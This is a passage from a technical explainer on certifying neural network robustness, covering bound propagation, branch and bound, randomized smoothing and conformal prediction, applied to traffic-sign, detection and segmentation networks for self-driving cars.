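The verifier has shown that y ≤ 4, which is true but does not prove y ≤ 2.5. The first ReLU can output 2 only if x₂ = 1, and the second only if x₂ = −1. Interval propagation adds the two maxima because it does not track that both ReLUs depend on the same x₂.

A linear relaxation keeps this connection by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. If a ReLU's input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, its graph lies below the line that joins its two end points:

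ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which removes the impossible combination, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. This is still too high for the proof because, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each ReLU outputs 1 but the line allows 1.5.

CROWN, a method published in 2018, applies this idea to deep networks. As Salman and colleagues explain, it starts with the output written as a weighted sum of the last layer's units and works backward. To find an upper bound, it replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line and each unit that has a negative weight with a lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until the formula contains only the network's inputs and its maximum is easy to calculate. The method needs no linear-program solver, and its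 computing time grows with the square of the number of layers.

Any lower line of the form αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the choice can decide whether a proof succeeds. For the one-input network f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 1), with x from 0 to 1, interval propagation gave f ≤ 2, too high to prove the limit of 1.5. The first ReLU is stable and equals 2x. The second has a minus sign in front of it, so an upper bound on f needs its lower line:

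f(x) ≤ 2x − α(2x − 1)

With α = 0, the bound is 2x, which reaches 2 and is no improvement, but with α = 1 it is exactly 1, the true maximum. A successor, α-CROWN, searches for good values of α by gradient ascent, the same kind of gradual adjustment used to train networks.

The mixed-integer encoding gives the same line if k may be any number between 0 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1. For the ReLUs in the two-input network, the encoding's limits are y ≤ 2 − 2k and y ≤ a + 2k. Adding them and dividing by two gives y ≤ a/2 + 1. Smaller values of U and L make this line tighter, which is one reason mixed-integer solvers benefit from good bounds.

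### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the two approaches. It starts with a bound on the whole problem that is quick to compute, and splits the problem into cases only where that bound is too loose. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes branch and bound as the basis of most modern verifiers.

For the two-input network, the linear bound of 3 failed, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂.

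If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs zero and y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Since x₁ − x₂ is at most 2, y ≤ 2, which proves the property in this case.

If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU passes its input on. Using the upper line for the second gives

y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3

This is no better than before, so the verifier splits again, this time on the sign of x₁ − x₂.

- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, both ReLUs pass their inputs on and y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
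- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs zero and y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

Every input belongs to one of the three closed cases, so y never exceeds 2 and the property is proven. Three cases were enough for the four combinations of signs because one bound covered both combinations with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. In a larger network, a single bound can rule out millions of combinations. The search also ends if the verifier finds an input that breaks the property. In the worst case, the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, because the bounds may be too loose to close a case until nearly every ReLU has a fixed sign.

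A verifier can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. Cutting the range of x₂ in half narrows the range of each sum, which tightens the lines. Each half gives y ≤ 2.67, which is still too high, but splitting the range into quarters gives bounds of 2.4 or less and proves the property. Input splitting works well when the input set has one or two parameters, such as the brightness and contrast of a dimmed photograph. It is infeasible for a PilotNet pixel ball, since halving the range of each of its 39,600 values would produce 2³⁹⁶⁰⁰ pieces.

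Splitting is also less conclusive for the curved functions in transformers' attention layers. Fixing the sign of a ReLU's input turns the ReLU into a straight line, but a curve stays curved however many times it is cut. Each cut only brings the enclosing lines closer to the curve, so no fixed number of cases guarantees that the search will end.

Engineers often solve a series of similar verification problems, for example to find the largest ε for which they can certify an image. Elsaleh and colleagues save time by recording combinations of signs that cannot occur together with a violation. A combination ruled out for one input set is also ruled out for every subset, so later runs on those subsets can skip it. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster in their tests, but the records, like certificates, are no longer valid once the network is retrained.

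### Why the bounds get looser

Errors in the bounds grow from layer to layer. Suppose the two-input network feeds y into another unit, ReLU(y − 2.5). Its true output is always zero, because y never exceeds 2. Interval propagation, which allows y to reach 4, gives an output of up to 1.5, and the linear bound of 3 gives up to 0.5. If the next layer multiplies this output by 10, the error becomes 15 or 5. The verifier also treats this stable unit as unstable, which adds a split that an exact bound would avoid. This compounding helps explain why Ghalan and colleagues found wider bounds in deeper networks with the same number of ReLUs.

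A wider input set loosens the bounds in two ways. For a ReLU whose input runs from −w to w, the upper line is w/2 too high at zero, so doubling the range doubles the largest error. Widening the set also makes more ReLUs unstable. In the example centered on x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.1, both ReLUs stay stable as long as each input moves by less than 0.35, and the linear bound is exact. Beyond that, the second ReLU becomes unstable and the bound has to include its upper line.

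Exact verification also slows down as the set of inputs widens. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 could not alter the advice. Changes of up to 0.05 took 22 minutes, and changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. Verifying an image network against bounded pixel changes presents the same difficulty, and such networks have far more inputs.

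Salman and colleagues showed that better lines can reduce the looseness only up to a limit. They considered every method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region (one without dents), using only the range of the ReLU's input. The tightest such region is a triangle, with the upper line on top and the ReLU's own graph as the other two sides. No method of this kind can give a better bound than the one computed from all the triangles together, a limit they call the convex relaxation barrier. For the two-input network the barrier is 3, so none of these methods can prove y ≤ 2.5 without splitting.

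To find out how much this matters in practice, the team computed the best possible bound for a range of networks, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster. For the digit classifier with 200 ReLUs and changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, a fast method certified 64.9% of the test images, the best possible relaxation certified 73.6%, and the mixed-integer verifier certified 86.5%. About 13% of the images could therefore be certified by an exact method but not by even the best relaxation.

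They also compared the largest change that each method could certify with the smallest change found that made the network misclassify an image. For digit classifiers trained without certification in mind, the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified change. The comparison used only ten images per network, and it may overstate how loose the certified bounds are, since a search for attacks can miss smaller ones.

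### Getting past the barrier

Splitting gets past the barrier because it narrows the range of a ReLU's input. In the case where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the triangle for that ReLU becomes a straight line. Verifiers can also add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that hold for the real network but rule out some of the impossible values that the relaxation allows.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduces tighter inequalities for a single ReLU. The triangle uses only the sum x₁ + x₂, while the new inequalities also use the separate limits on x₁ and x₂. In the two-input network, x₁ is at most 1, so x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + x₂. Since x₂ is at least −1, 1 + x₂ is never negative, and therefore

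ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂

The same reasoning for the second ReLU gives

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂

Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum, without any splits. The triangle is looser because its bound on the first ReLU depends on the inputs only through their sum. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the sum is zero, and the triangle allows the first ReLU to output as much as 1, while the new inequality allows only 0.

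A ReLU with many inputs has a huge number of such inequalities, so a verifier has to search for the useful ones. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* presents two algorithms to find them and reports that the faster one beats the best possible method within the barrier. Cutting planes reduce the need for splitting, but the worst case is still exponential, because finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is as hard as the original verification problem.

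α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, combines most of these techniques. According to Ladner and colleagues, it computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, optimizes the slopes of the lines, and incorporates each split's conditions into the bounds. It also adds cutting planes and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

### Training networks to be verified

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training images, whereas certified training adjusts them to reduce a computed bound on the worst error over a whole input set around each image. This tends to produce weights for which the bounds are tight. Even interval propagation can work well on these networks, as Salman and colleagues note, although its bounds are often very loose for networks trained in other ways.

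The team trained two digit classifiers with the same 200-ReLU design to resist changes of 0.1 per pixel. With adversarial training, which uses attacked images as extra examples, the fast method certified only 28.7% of test images. With certified training, it certified 81.7%. The mixed-integer verifier reached an answer for every image on this second classifier within its time limit and certified 85.6%. Certified training raised the error rate on unaltered images from 3.3% to 4.1%.

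Networks certified against larger changes misclassified many more unaltered images: 15.7% at 0.2, 39.2% at 0.3 and 68% at 0.4. The same design misclassified about 2% after ordinary training. Making a network less sensitive to its input can tighten its bounds, but some sensitivity is necessary to tell a 3 from an 8.

Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained with recent methods on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two datasets of small color photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, while TinyImageNet has 200 classes and larger images, at 64 by 64 pixels. The team ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

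| Pictures and largest change per pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Checks timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
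| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary classifiers have exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for years. Certified training for changes of two brightness levels lowers that accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and training for eight levels lowers it by nearly forty. The eight-level classifier gets more than four in ten ordinary pictures wrong, an error rate that would make it useless for driving no matter how well it resisted tampering.

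The timeouts also make the networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the wider network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, 60.28% compared with 66.04%. But if every image that timed out is safe, the wider network's true figure is higher, 74.61% compared with 72.62%, so we can't tell from these results which network is more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 checks used up their 1,000 seconds without an answer, a total of almost 35 days of computing.

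These pictures are also much smaller than those from a car's camera. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and even PilotNet's cropped camera picture has about thirteen times as many. For classifiers too large for bound propagation, researchers have used randomized smoothing, which derives a guarantee from many noisy copies of an input. That guarantee holds only with high probability.

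## Guarantees obtained by sampling

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier f with a new classifier g. To label a picture x, a program makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and runs f on all of them. The most common label is g's answer. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Researchers usually set σ to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which makes the copies much noisier than an ordinary photograph.

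Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label. If p is above one half, g gives the same label to every picture whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The Euclidean distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their pixel values. Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Since 99% of the curve lies below 2.33, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is therefore about 1.16.

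Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often it gives that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower bound is about 0.990, which gives the radius of 1.16. The second step uses fresh copies because the label was chosen for winning the first count, so that count would tend to overstate its share.

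### Why the size of the network doesn't matter

The noisy copies of a picture x form a cloud around x. Changing x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ, and the new cloud overlaps the original.

Suppose an opponent designs f to make this change do the most damage. With p = 0.99, f may mislabel only 1% of the first cloud, and the opponent wants the mislabeled region to contain as much of the second cloud as possible. The best points to mislabel are those with the highest ratio of second-cloud density to first-cloud density. For two bell curves of equal width, this ratio grows steadily in the direction of δ, so the opponent should mislabel everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, placed 2.33σ from x so that 1% of the first cloud lies beyond it.

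Against this worst f, the winning label's share of the second cloud is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With σ = 0.5, a change of size 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to 91%, and a change of size 1 lowers it to 63%. The share reaches 50% at size 1.16. No other f with the same p can give a lower share for a change of the same size, so g's answer stays the same for any change smaller than 1.16.

The argument uses only one fact about f, the probability p, so it works no matter how many ReLUs f has or whether it contains the curved functions that make branch and bound less conclusive. A larger network takes longer to run on each copy, but the number of copies stays the same. Cohen and colleagues could therefore certify a network on full-resolution images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which they say no other certified defense had managed. They also proved that no larger radius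 is valid if p is all that is known about f, because f might be the flat-boundary classifier.

### The radius on a camera picture

A radius of 1.16 allows one pixel value to change from black to white, but it allows very little change across the whole picture. A 640-by-480 color picture has 921,600 values, and the square root of that is 960. A uniform change in brightness can therefore be at most 1.16/960 per value, or about 0.3 of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too small for the camera to record.

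If a typical pixel value is 0.4, the 30% dimming in the dusk example changes it by 0.12 and moves the whole picture a distance of about 115, roughly 100 times the certified radius. Even for a 20-by-20-pixel sticker, which covers 1,200 values, the certificate allows an average change of only eight or nine levels, which is enough for a faint tint on the stop sign but not for black and white tape.

Collecting more votes increases R only slightly. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5, this limit is half a brightness level per value. A million copies would raise it only to about 4.3σ.

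The 0.1% chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces a false certificate is easier to reduce. With the same 100,000 copies, cutting it to one in a billion would lower the limit on R only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

### The time it takes

A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. To certify every frame with 100,000 copies, the car would have to run the network once every 0.33 microseconds. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture on a single graphics card. The camera would record 3,300 frames in that time.

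Developers can compute certificates in advance for a set of test photographs and report certified accuracy. The certificates apply to the smoothed classifier g, so the car has to run g. Running the base network f once on the image without added noise is faster but gives no guarantee.

Running g without computing a radius takes fewer copies. With 100 copies, each prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, still longer than four frames. With that many copies, g abstained on 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can also provoke abstentions by changing the picture until the vote is almost tied. The car then gets no answer, although the certificate remains true because the winning label is still ahead.

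Changing how the votes are counted can invalidate the certificate. A developer might, for example, discard copies on which f is unsure. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a system that discards nine copies in ten. If a label wins nine-tenths of the remaining votes, p appears to be 0.9, but only 9% of all copies were both kept and given that label, and the proof applies to this second figure. In one of their examples, putting the first figure into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the label changes at a distance of 0.1. They also found label changes within the computed radius when using an existing filter on an image classifier. Their simplest remedy is to keep the discarded copies in the total when computing the probabilities, which gives a radius of exactly 0.1 in the example.

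### Noise, accuracy and the number of pixels

Doubling σ doubles R if p stays the same, but f then has to classify noisier images. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, g's ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

For the 640-by-480 picture, a guarantee needs a radius of about 3.8 to cover a uniform change of one brightness level. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, this requires σ to be about 1, so a typical noisy pixel is off by the full range from black to white. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that the noise is much larger than the guaranteed radius. A typical noisy copy lies σ√d from the original, where d is the number of values in the picture. At σ = 0.5, the network has to recognize copies at a distance of 480 to get a guarantee with a radius of 1.16.

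The same factor of √d appears when a developer certifies a pixel ball. The corners of a ball of size ε are ε√d from its center, so a Euclidean certificate of radius R covers the ball only if ε is less than R/√d.

Other kinds of noise don't avoid this. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that if the noise for each pixel value is drawn independently from the same distribution, the largest pixel ball that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Their proof uses a change that shifts every value equally, like the change in brightness above. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed that for any noise distribution to guarantee a fixed ε for all classifiers, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion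 to d for at least 99% of the values. Gaussian noise, with its radius divided by √d, is close to the best possible.

Whether this rules out smoothing for high-resolution cameras depends on whether the extra pixels add detail or widen the view. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If a camera records the same scene with twice the width and height in pixels, four pixels cover the area that one did before. Averaging those four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double, which offsets the doubling of √d. But if the extra pixels come from a wider view, a distant pedestrian still covers only 20 by 40 pixels and disappears in the noise at the same σ as before, while √d has grown.

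The two theorems also assume that the vote is all that is known about f. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), double sampling also measures the vote under a second noise distribution, which covers only part of the first. This rules out some of the worst classifiers, and its developers proved that the method can certify a radius that grows with √d.

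### Removing the noise first

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier f on noisy pictures. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) proposed keeping an existing classifier and first passing each picture through a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise. The proof still holds, because f can be any classifier, including a denoiser followed by an existing classifier.

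*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from noise and removing it in many steps. The team ran the model only once on each noisy copy, because repeated steps added realistic details that were not in the original. The denoiser had 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million. Networks this large would be far beyond the exact methods, which struggled with 200 ReLUs.

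In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) observed that the denoiser misjudges the noise and passes on images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for the noise that misled the classifier most and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

The table gives the certified accuracy each team reported on ImageNet. The second column shows how much each value would change if the radius were spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture.

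| Euclidean radius | Brightness levels per value | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their three-point lead at radius 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The gap at radius 3 is too large for chance to explain.

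These results compare well with those of bound propagation. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56 of their 100 pictures at radius 1.5, which is almost exactly the size of a change of one brightness level in every value. The networks Ladner and colleagues tested had a certified accuracy of about 28% for one level on TinyImageNet, which has smaller pictures and fewer classes. The comparison is biased toward smoothing, because its networks were much larger and its certificates have a small chance of being false.

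Denoising also makes each vote slower. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per picture on a data-center graphics processor. At that rate, the 10,000 copies they used for each ImageNet certificate would take more than four hours. They also found that when the noise is strong, the denoiser may add features of a different class. On a street, it could turn a pedestrian into part of a hedge. If this happened in most copies, g could receive a valid certificate for the wrong label.

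### Adding noise to the dimming instead

Much of the difficulty comes from adding noise to 921,600 separate values. When a change has a single cause, such as dusk, the program can randomize that cause instead. It makes many copies of the picture, each multiplied by a random factor eᵗ, where t is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. It then takes a vote over the copies.

The earlier proof still works because dimming a picture by eˢ and then by eᵗ is the same as dimming it once by eˢ⁺ᵗ. Dusk therefore only moves the center of the cloud, which now has one dimension. The vote keeps its label for every s with

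|s| < σΦ⁻¹(p)

The 30% dimming corresponds to s = ln 0.7, or about −0.36. If f labels 99% of the copies correctly, σ = 0.16 is enough to certify the label against this dimming. Noise of that size typically brightens or dims the picture by around 15%, which leaves the pedestrian clearly visible. The certified change is about 100 times as large as the one certified with pixel noise, and the network's task is easier.

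Mohapatra and colleagues' extra layer similarly reduced dimming to one or two unknowns, but a verifier still had to bound the outputs of the network after it. Smoothing over the dimming factor works for networks too large to bound this way.

The method needs transformations that combine exactly, but many combine only approximately. Rotating a picture by 5 degrees and then by 10 is not quite the same as rotating it by 15, because each rotation averages neighboring pixels. The certificate then has to include a bound on this error. Rounding in the camera causes a smaller error of the same kind. A certificate for dimming also doesn't cover other changes to the image, such as those caused by stickers or street lamps.

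### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses samples, but it guarantees how often a bound will hold on new data. Suppose a network estimates the car's distance from the lane center. An engineer makes 999 test drives, records the size of the network's error at one random moment in each, and takes the 990th smallest error as the bound. On a new drive, the error at a random moment will be within this bound with a probability of at least 99%.

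For N recorded errors and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the error at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places among the old ones, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. As with smoothing, the size of the network doesn't matter.

This reasoning assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Errors from independent drives under the same conditions are exchangeable. If all 999 test drives were in sunshine and the new one is in fog, the new error is more likely to be near the top of the list, and the guarantee no longer holds.

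Frames from the same drive are also a problem, because the error in one frame resembles the error in the frame before. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes a common workaround that computes a separate bound for each time step and divides α among the steps. For ten seconds at 30 frames per second, an overall failure rate of 1% allows each frame a failure rate of one in 30,000. The engineer would need at least 29,999 test drives to get any bound from the formula. Treating each drive as a single data point, for example by recording only its largest error, takes far fewer drives but applies that largest error to every frame. Geng and colleagues use bounds that depend on the vehicle's state to calculate where the vehicle could go.

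A proof over an input set covers every input in the set, but a conformal guarantee permits a failure rate of α and doesn't limit how bad the failures are. If 1% of driving takes place at dusk, a network could be badly wrong in every dusk frame and still satisfy a 99% guarantee. Randomized smoothing is closer to a proof in this respect. An unlucky draw of noise can make its certificate false, but a true certificate covers every image within the radius, including those an attacker would choose.

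Some verification tools now offer conformal guarantees alongside proofs. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present a verifier that can either compute a set containing every possible output or run the network on sampled inputs and derive a conformal bound. They intend the second option for networks too large for exact analysis, such as those that segment lung X-rays. Sampling could support a 99.9% guarantee over a pixel ball around a stop sign image even if the ball contained a successful attack, because the images that fool the network may make up much less than a thousandth of the ball.

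## Certified results for perception: signs, detection, segmentation and lidar

### Traffic signs

Traffic sign classification suits verification because the network takes one small image and returns one label, so a certificate only has to state local robustness. Mohapatra and colleagues certified robustness on German signs to large changes in lightness and angle, but only to very small blank squares in the image.

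A sticker is more dangerous than a blank square because an attacker chooses its colors. In 2020, Levine and Feizi published a defense that certifies against stickers by counting votes. The network classifies the sign from one narrow vertical strip of the picture at a time, and each strip's result counts as one vote. Suppose the picture is 32 pixels wide and each strip is 4 pixels wide, with one strip starting at every column and the last few wrapping around. A sticker 5 pixels wide then touches at most 8 of the 32 strips. At worst, this moves 8 votes from the winning label to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 16 votes proves that no such sticker can change the answer. The proof uses no random noise and holds for any colors.

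This can work for a stop sign, whose red surface shows up in most strips, but it can fail for speed limits. If the signs for 30 and 80 km/h differ only in the first digit, which is 8 pixels wide, only 11 strips contain any part of that digit. The other 21 look the same on both signs, so any votes they give to "30" count against the label "80" when the sign is an 80. The leads on the two signs can therefore add up to at most 22 votes, but certifying both would take more than 32. This failure is correct, since a 5-pixel sticker could turn the 3 into an 8, and a human driver would misread the sign too.

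All these certificates apply to images already cropped around the sign. In a car, another network has to find the sign first. That network may miss the sign or place the crop a few pixels off, which may exceed the 2.8-pixel shift that Mohapatra and colleagues could certify on average.

### Object detection

A detector takes the whole camera picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" and a score for how likely it is to contain an object. The list has no fixed length or order. If a faint change in the picture makes the detector report the same two cars in the opposite order, a number-by-number comparison of the lists shows large differences that don't matter for driving.

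The detector's last step, non-maximum suppression, adds to the problem. Detectors propose many overlapping boxes for each object, and this step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. If two proposals for the same pedestrian score 0.81 and 0.80, a small change to the image can reverse their ranking and shift the reported box by several pixels.

A certificate for a detector therefore needs a tolerance. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

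IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. A certificate can guarantee that, for every picture in the input set, the detector reports a box with the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

In *Detection as Regression* (2020), Chiang, Kumar and colleagues presented what they describe as the first certified defense for object detectors. They compute a range for the position of each edge of a box. The overlap with the true box (IoU) is lowest when every edge is at one end of its range, so a program only has to check 16 boxes. If a distant pedestrian's true box is 20 pixels wide and 40 high, and each edge can move by 3 pixels, the worst case is a box shrunk on all sides to 14 by 34, with an IoU of about 0.6. At 4 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.48 and the certificate fails. For a nearby car with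 a box of 200 by 100, the same 4 pixels leave an IoU of 0.88.

To get the edge ranges, the team used a form of randomized smoothing that takes medians instead of votes. The program runs the detector on many noisy copies of the picture and reports the median position of each edge. If the picture then changes by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the old positions:

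Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

This follows from the result for classifiers. Whether the edge is to the left of a given line is a yes-or-no question, so the earlier formula limits how far the share of "yes" answers can move. With the team's values of σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, a share of 7.5% can rise to 50% at most, so the median can't move below the old 7.5th percentile or, by the same reasoning, above the 92.5th. The program used 2,000 copies and set the bounds further out to allow for sampling error, at roughly the 100th position from each end.

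Averaging the boxes would work badly here. If the detector boxes a pedestrian on the left curb in half the copies and one on the right curb in the other half, the mean box is in the middle of an empty road. The median puts each edge where the detector put it in at least one copy, although the four edges may come from different copies.

The program also has to match boxes across the copies. Chiang and colleagues sorted the boxes by location and grouped them by label and by cell in a 3-by-3 grid. Because of the grouping by label, a dog detected in only some of the copies doesn't change the numbering of the cars.

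On 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, the widely used detector YOLOv3 had an average precision of 48.7% on its own and 32.0% with smoothing, and its certified score was 4.2%. Average precision combines the share of objects found with the share of reported boxes that are correct. Without smoothing, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN scored slightly higher than YOLOv3, but their certified scores were below 2%.

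Even that 4.2% applies to very small changes. A distance of 0.36, spread evenly over a 640-by-480 color image, changes each color value by about a tenth of one brightness level.

The smoothed detector may be much more robust than the certified bound. When the team attacked it directly, the share of objects it found fell by only 1.1%, and they concluded that their bound was probably quite loose. The attack is limited evidence, because noise makes a smoothed detector hard to attack and the team estimated the direction of each attack step from only five noisy samples. Each prediction takes 2,000 runs of the detector, which is far too many for a moving car.

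None of this involved driving scenes. Three years later, Luo, Ma and Han (2023), in *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild*, still found hardly any verification benchmarks for object detection or segmentation on the road. They proposed some, including one for detectors that disturbs a patch of the image. This is more like a sticker or a splash of mud than faint noise over every pixel is, but a benchmark only defines the problems to be verified.

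### Segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. Its output always has the same size and order, which avoids the problem of matching boxes, but the number of labels makes certification difficult. Images in Cityscapes, a standard collection of street photographs taken from a car, are 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so certifying one requires a separate certificate for each of its roughly 2.1 million pixels.

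Requiring every label to stay the same would fail on almost any picture, because the network's prediction is always uncertain for some pixel on an object's edge. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, let the program abstain on such pixels and certify the rest. They certify a pixel only if the probability of its most common label is above a fixed threshold τ. All certified pixels share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25.

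Statistical errors also accumulate across pixels. If each pixel's test had a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying the pixel, one picture could contain about 2,100 false certificates. The simplest way to keep the chance of even one false certificate at 0.1% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.1% by the number of pixels, so each test may have only about a 5 in 10 billion chance of wrongly certifying its pixel.

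This correction determines how many noisy copies the program needs. If a label's true probability were only 0.75, it would win all of 100 votes with a probability of 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. A unanimous vote is therefore strong enough evidence, and so is a vote with two dissents. With τ = 0.95, a unanimous vote of 100 could happen by luck 0.6% of the time, which is too often for any pixel to pass. A pixel then needs at least 419 copies to pass, and Fischer and colleagues used 500.

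They also used Holm's correction, which is less strict. It tests the clearest pixels first and relaxes the requirement as pixels pass. In a Cityscapes image with 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel can have three dissenting votes instead of two once about 77% of the pixels have passed.

The table shows some of their results for HRNetV2, a standard segmentation network, on 100 Cityscapes images. The scale is the size at which the network processed each image before the program enlarged the network's output again.

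| Certified radius | Noise σ | Scale | Correct and certified | Abstained | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.25 | Half | 88% | 6% | 76 |
| 0.34 | 0.5 | Half | 86% | 10% | 76 |
| 0.34 | 0.5 | Full | 34% | 40% | 92 |
| 0.41 | 0.25 | Quarter | 83% | 11% | 229 |
| 0.82 | 0.5 | Quarter | 77% | 20% | 230 |

Shrinking the image averages out some of the noise, which is why results are so much better at half scale than at full scale for the same noise level. An ordinary network labels 96% of the pixels correctly at half scale, so the loss in accuracy looks modest.

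Small objects barely affect pixel accuracy, though. Road, buildings and sky fill most of a street picture, while a pedestrian of 20 by 40 pixels makes up 0.04% of it. The program could abstain on that whole pedestrian without changing any number in the table. Mean IoU, which gives each class equal weight, fell from 0.76 for the ordinary network to 0.54 for the certified one at half scale. The certified changes are also even fainter than for detection. Spread over all 6.3 million values of a picture, the largest radius in the table allows each value to change by less than a tenth of a brightness level.

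*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) reduced abstentions by allowing vaguer labels. If a pixel's label switches between "person" and "rider" in the noisy copies, the program can certify it as "human". The program uses a separate set of copies to choose how vague each pixel's label should be, so that the choice doesn't bias the test. On Cityscapes, abstentions fell from 7.3% to 5.2% of all pixels, and from 19.3% to 13.7% at the borders between objects.

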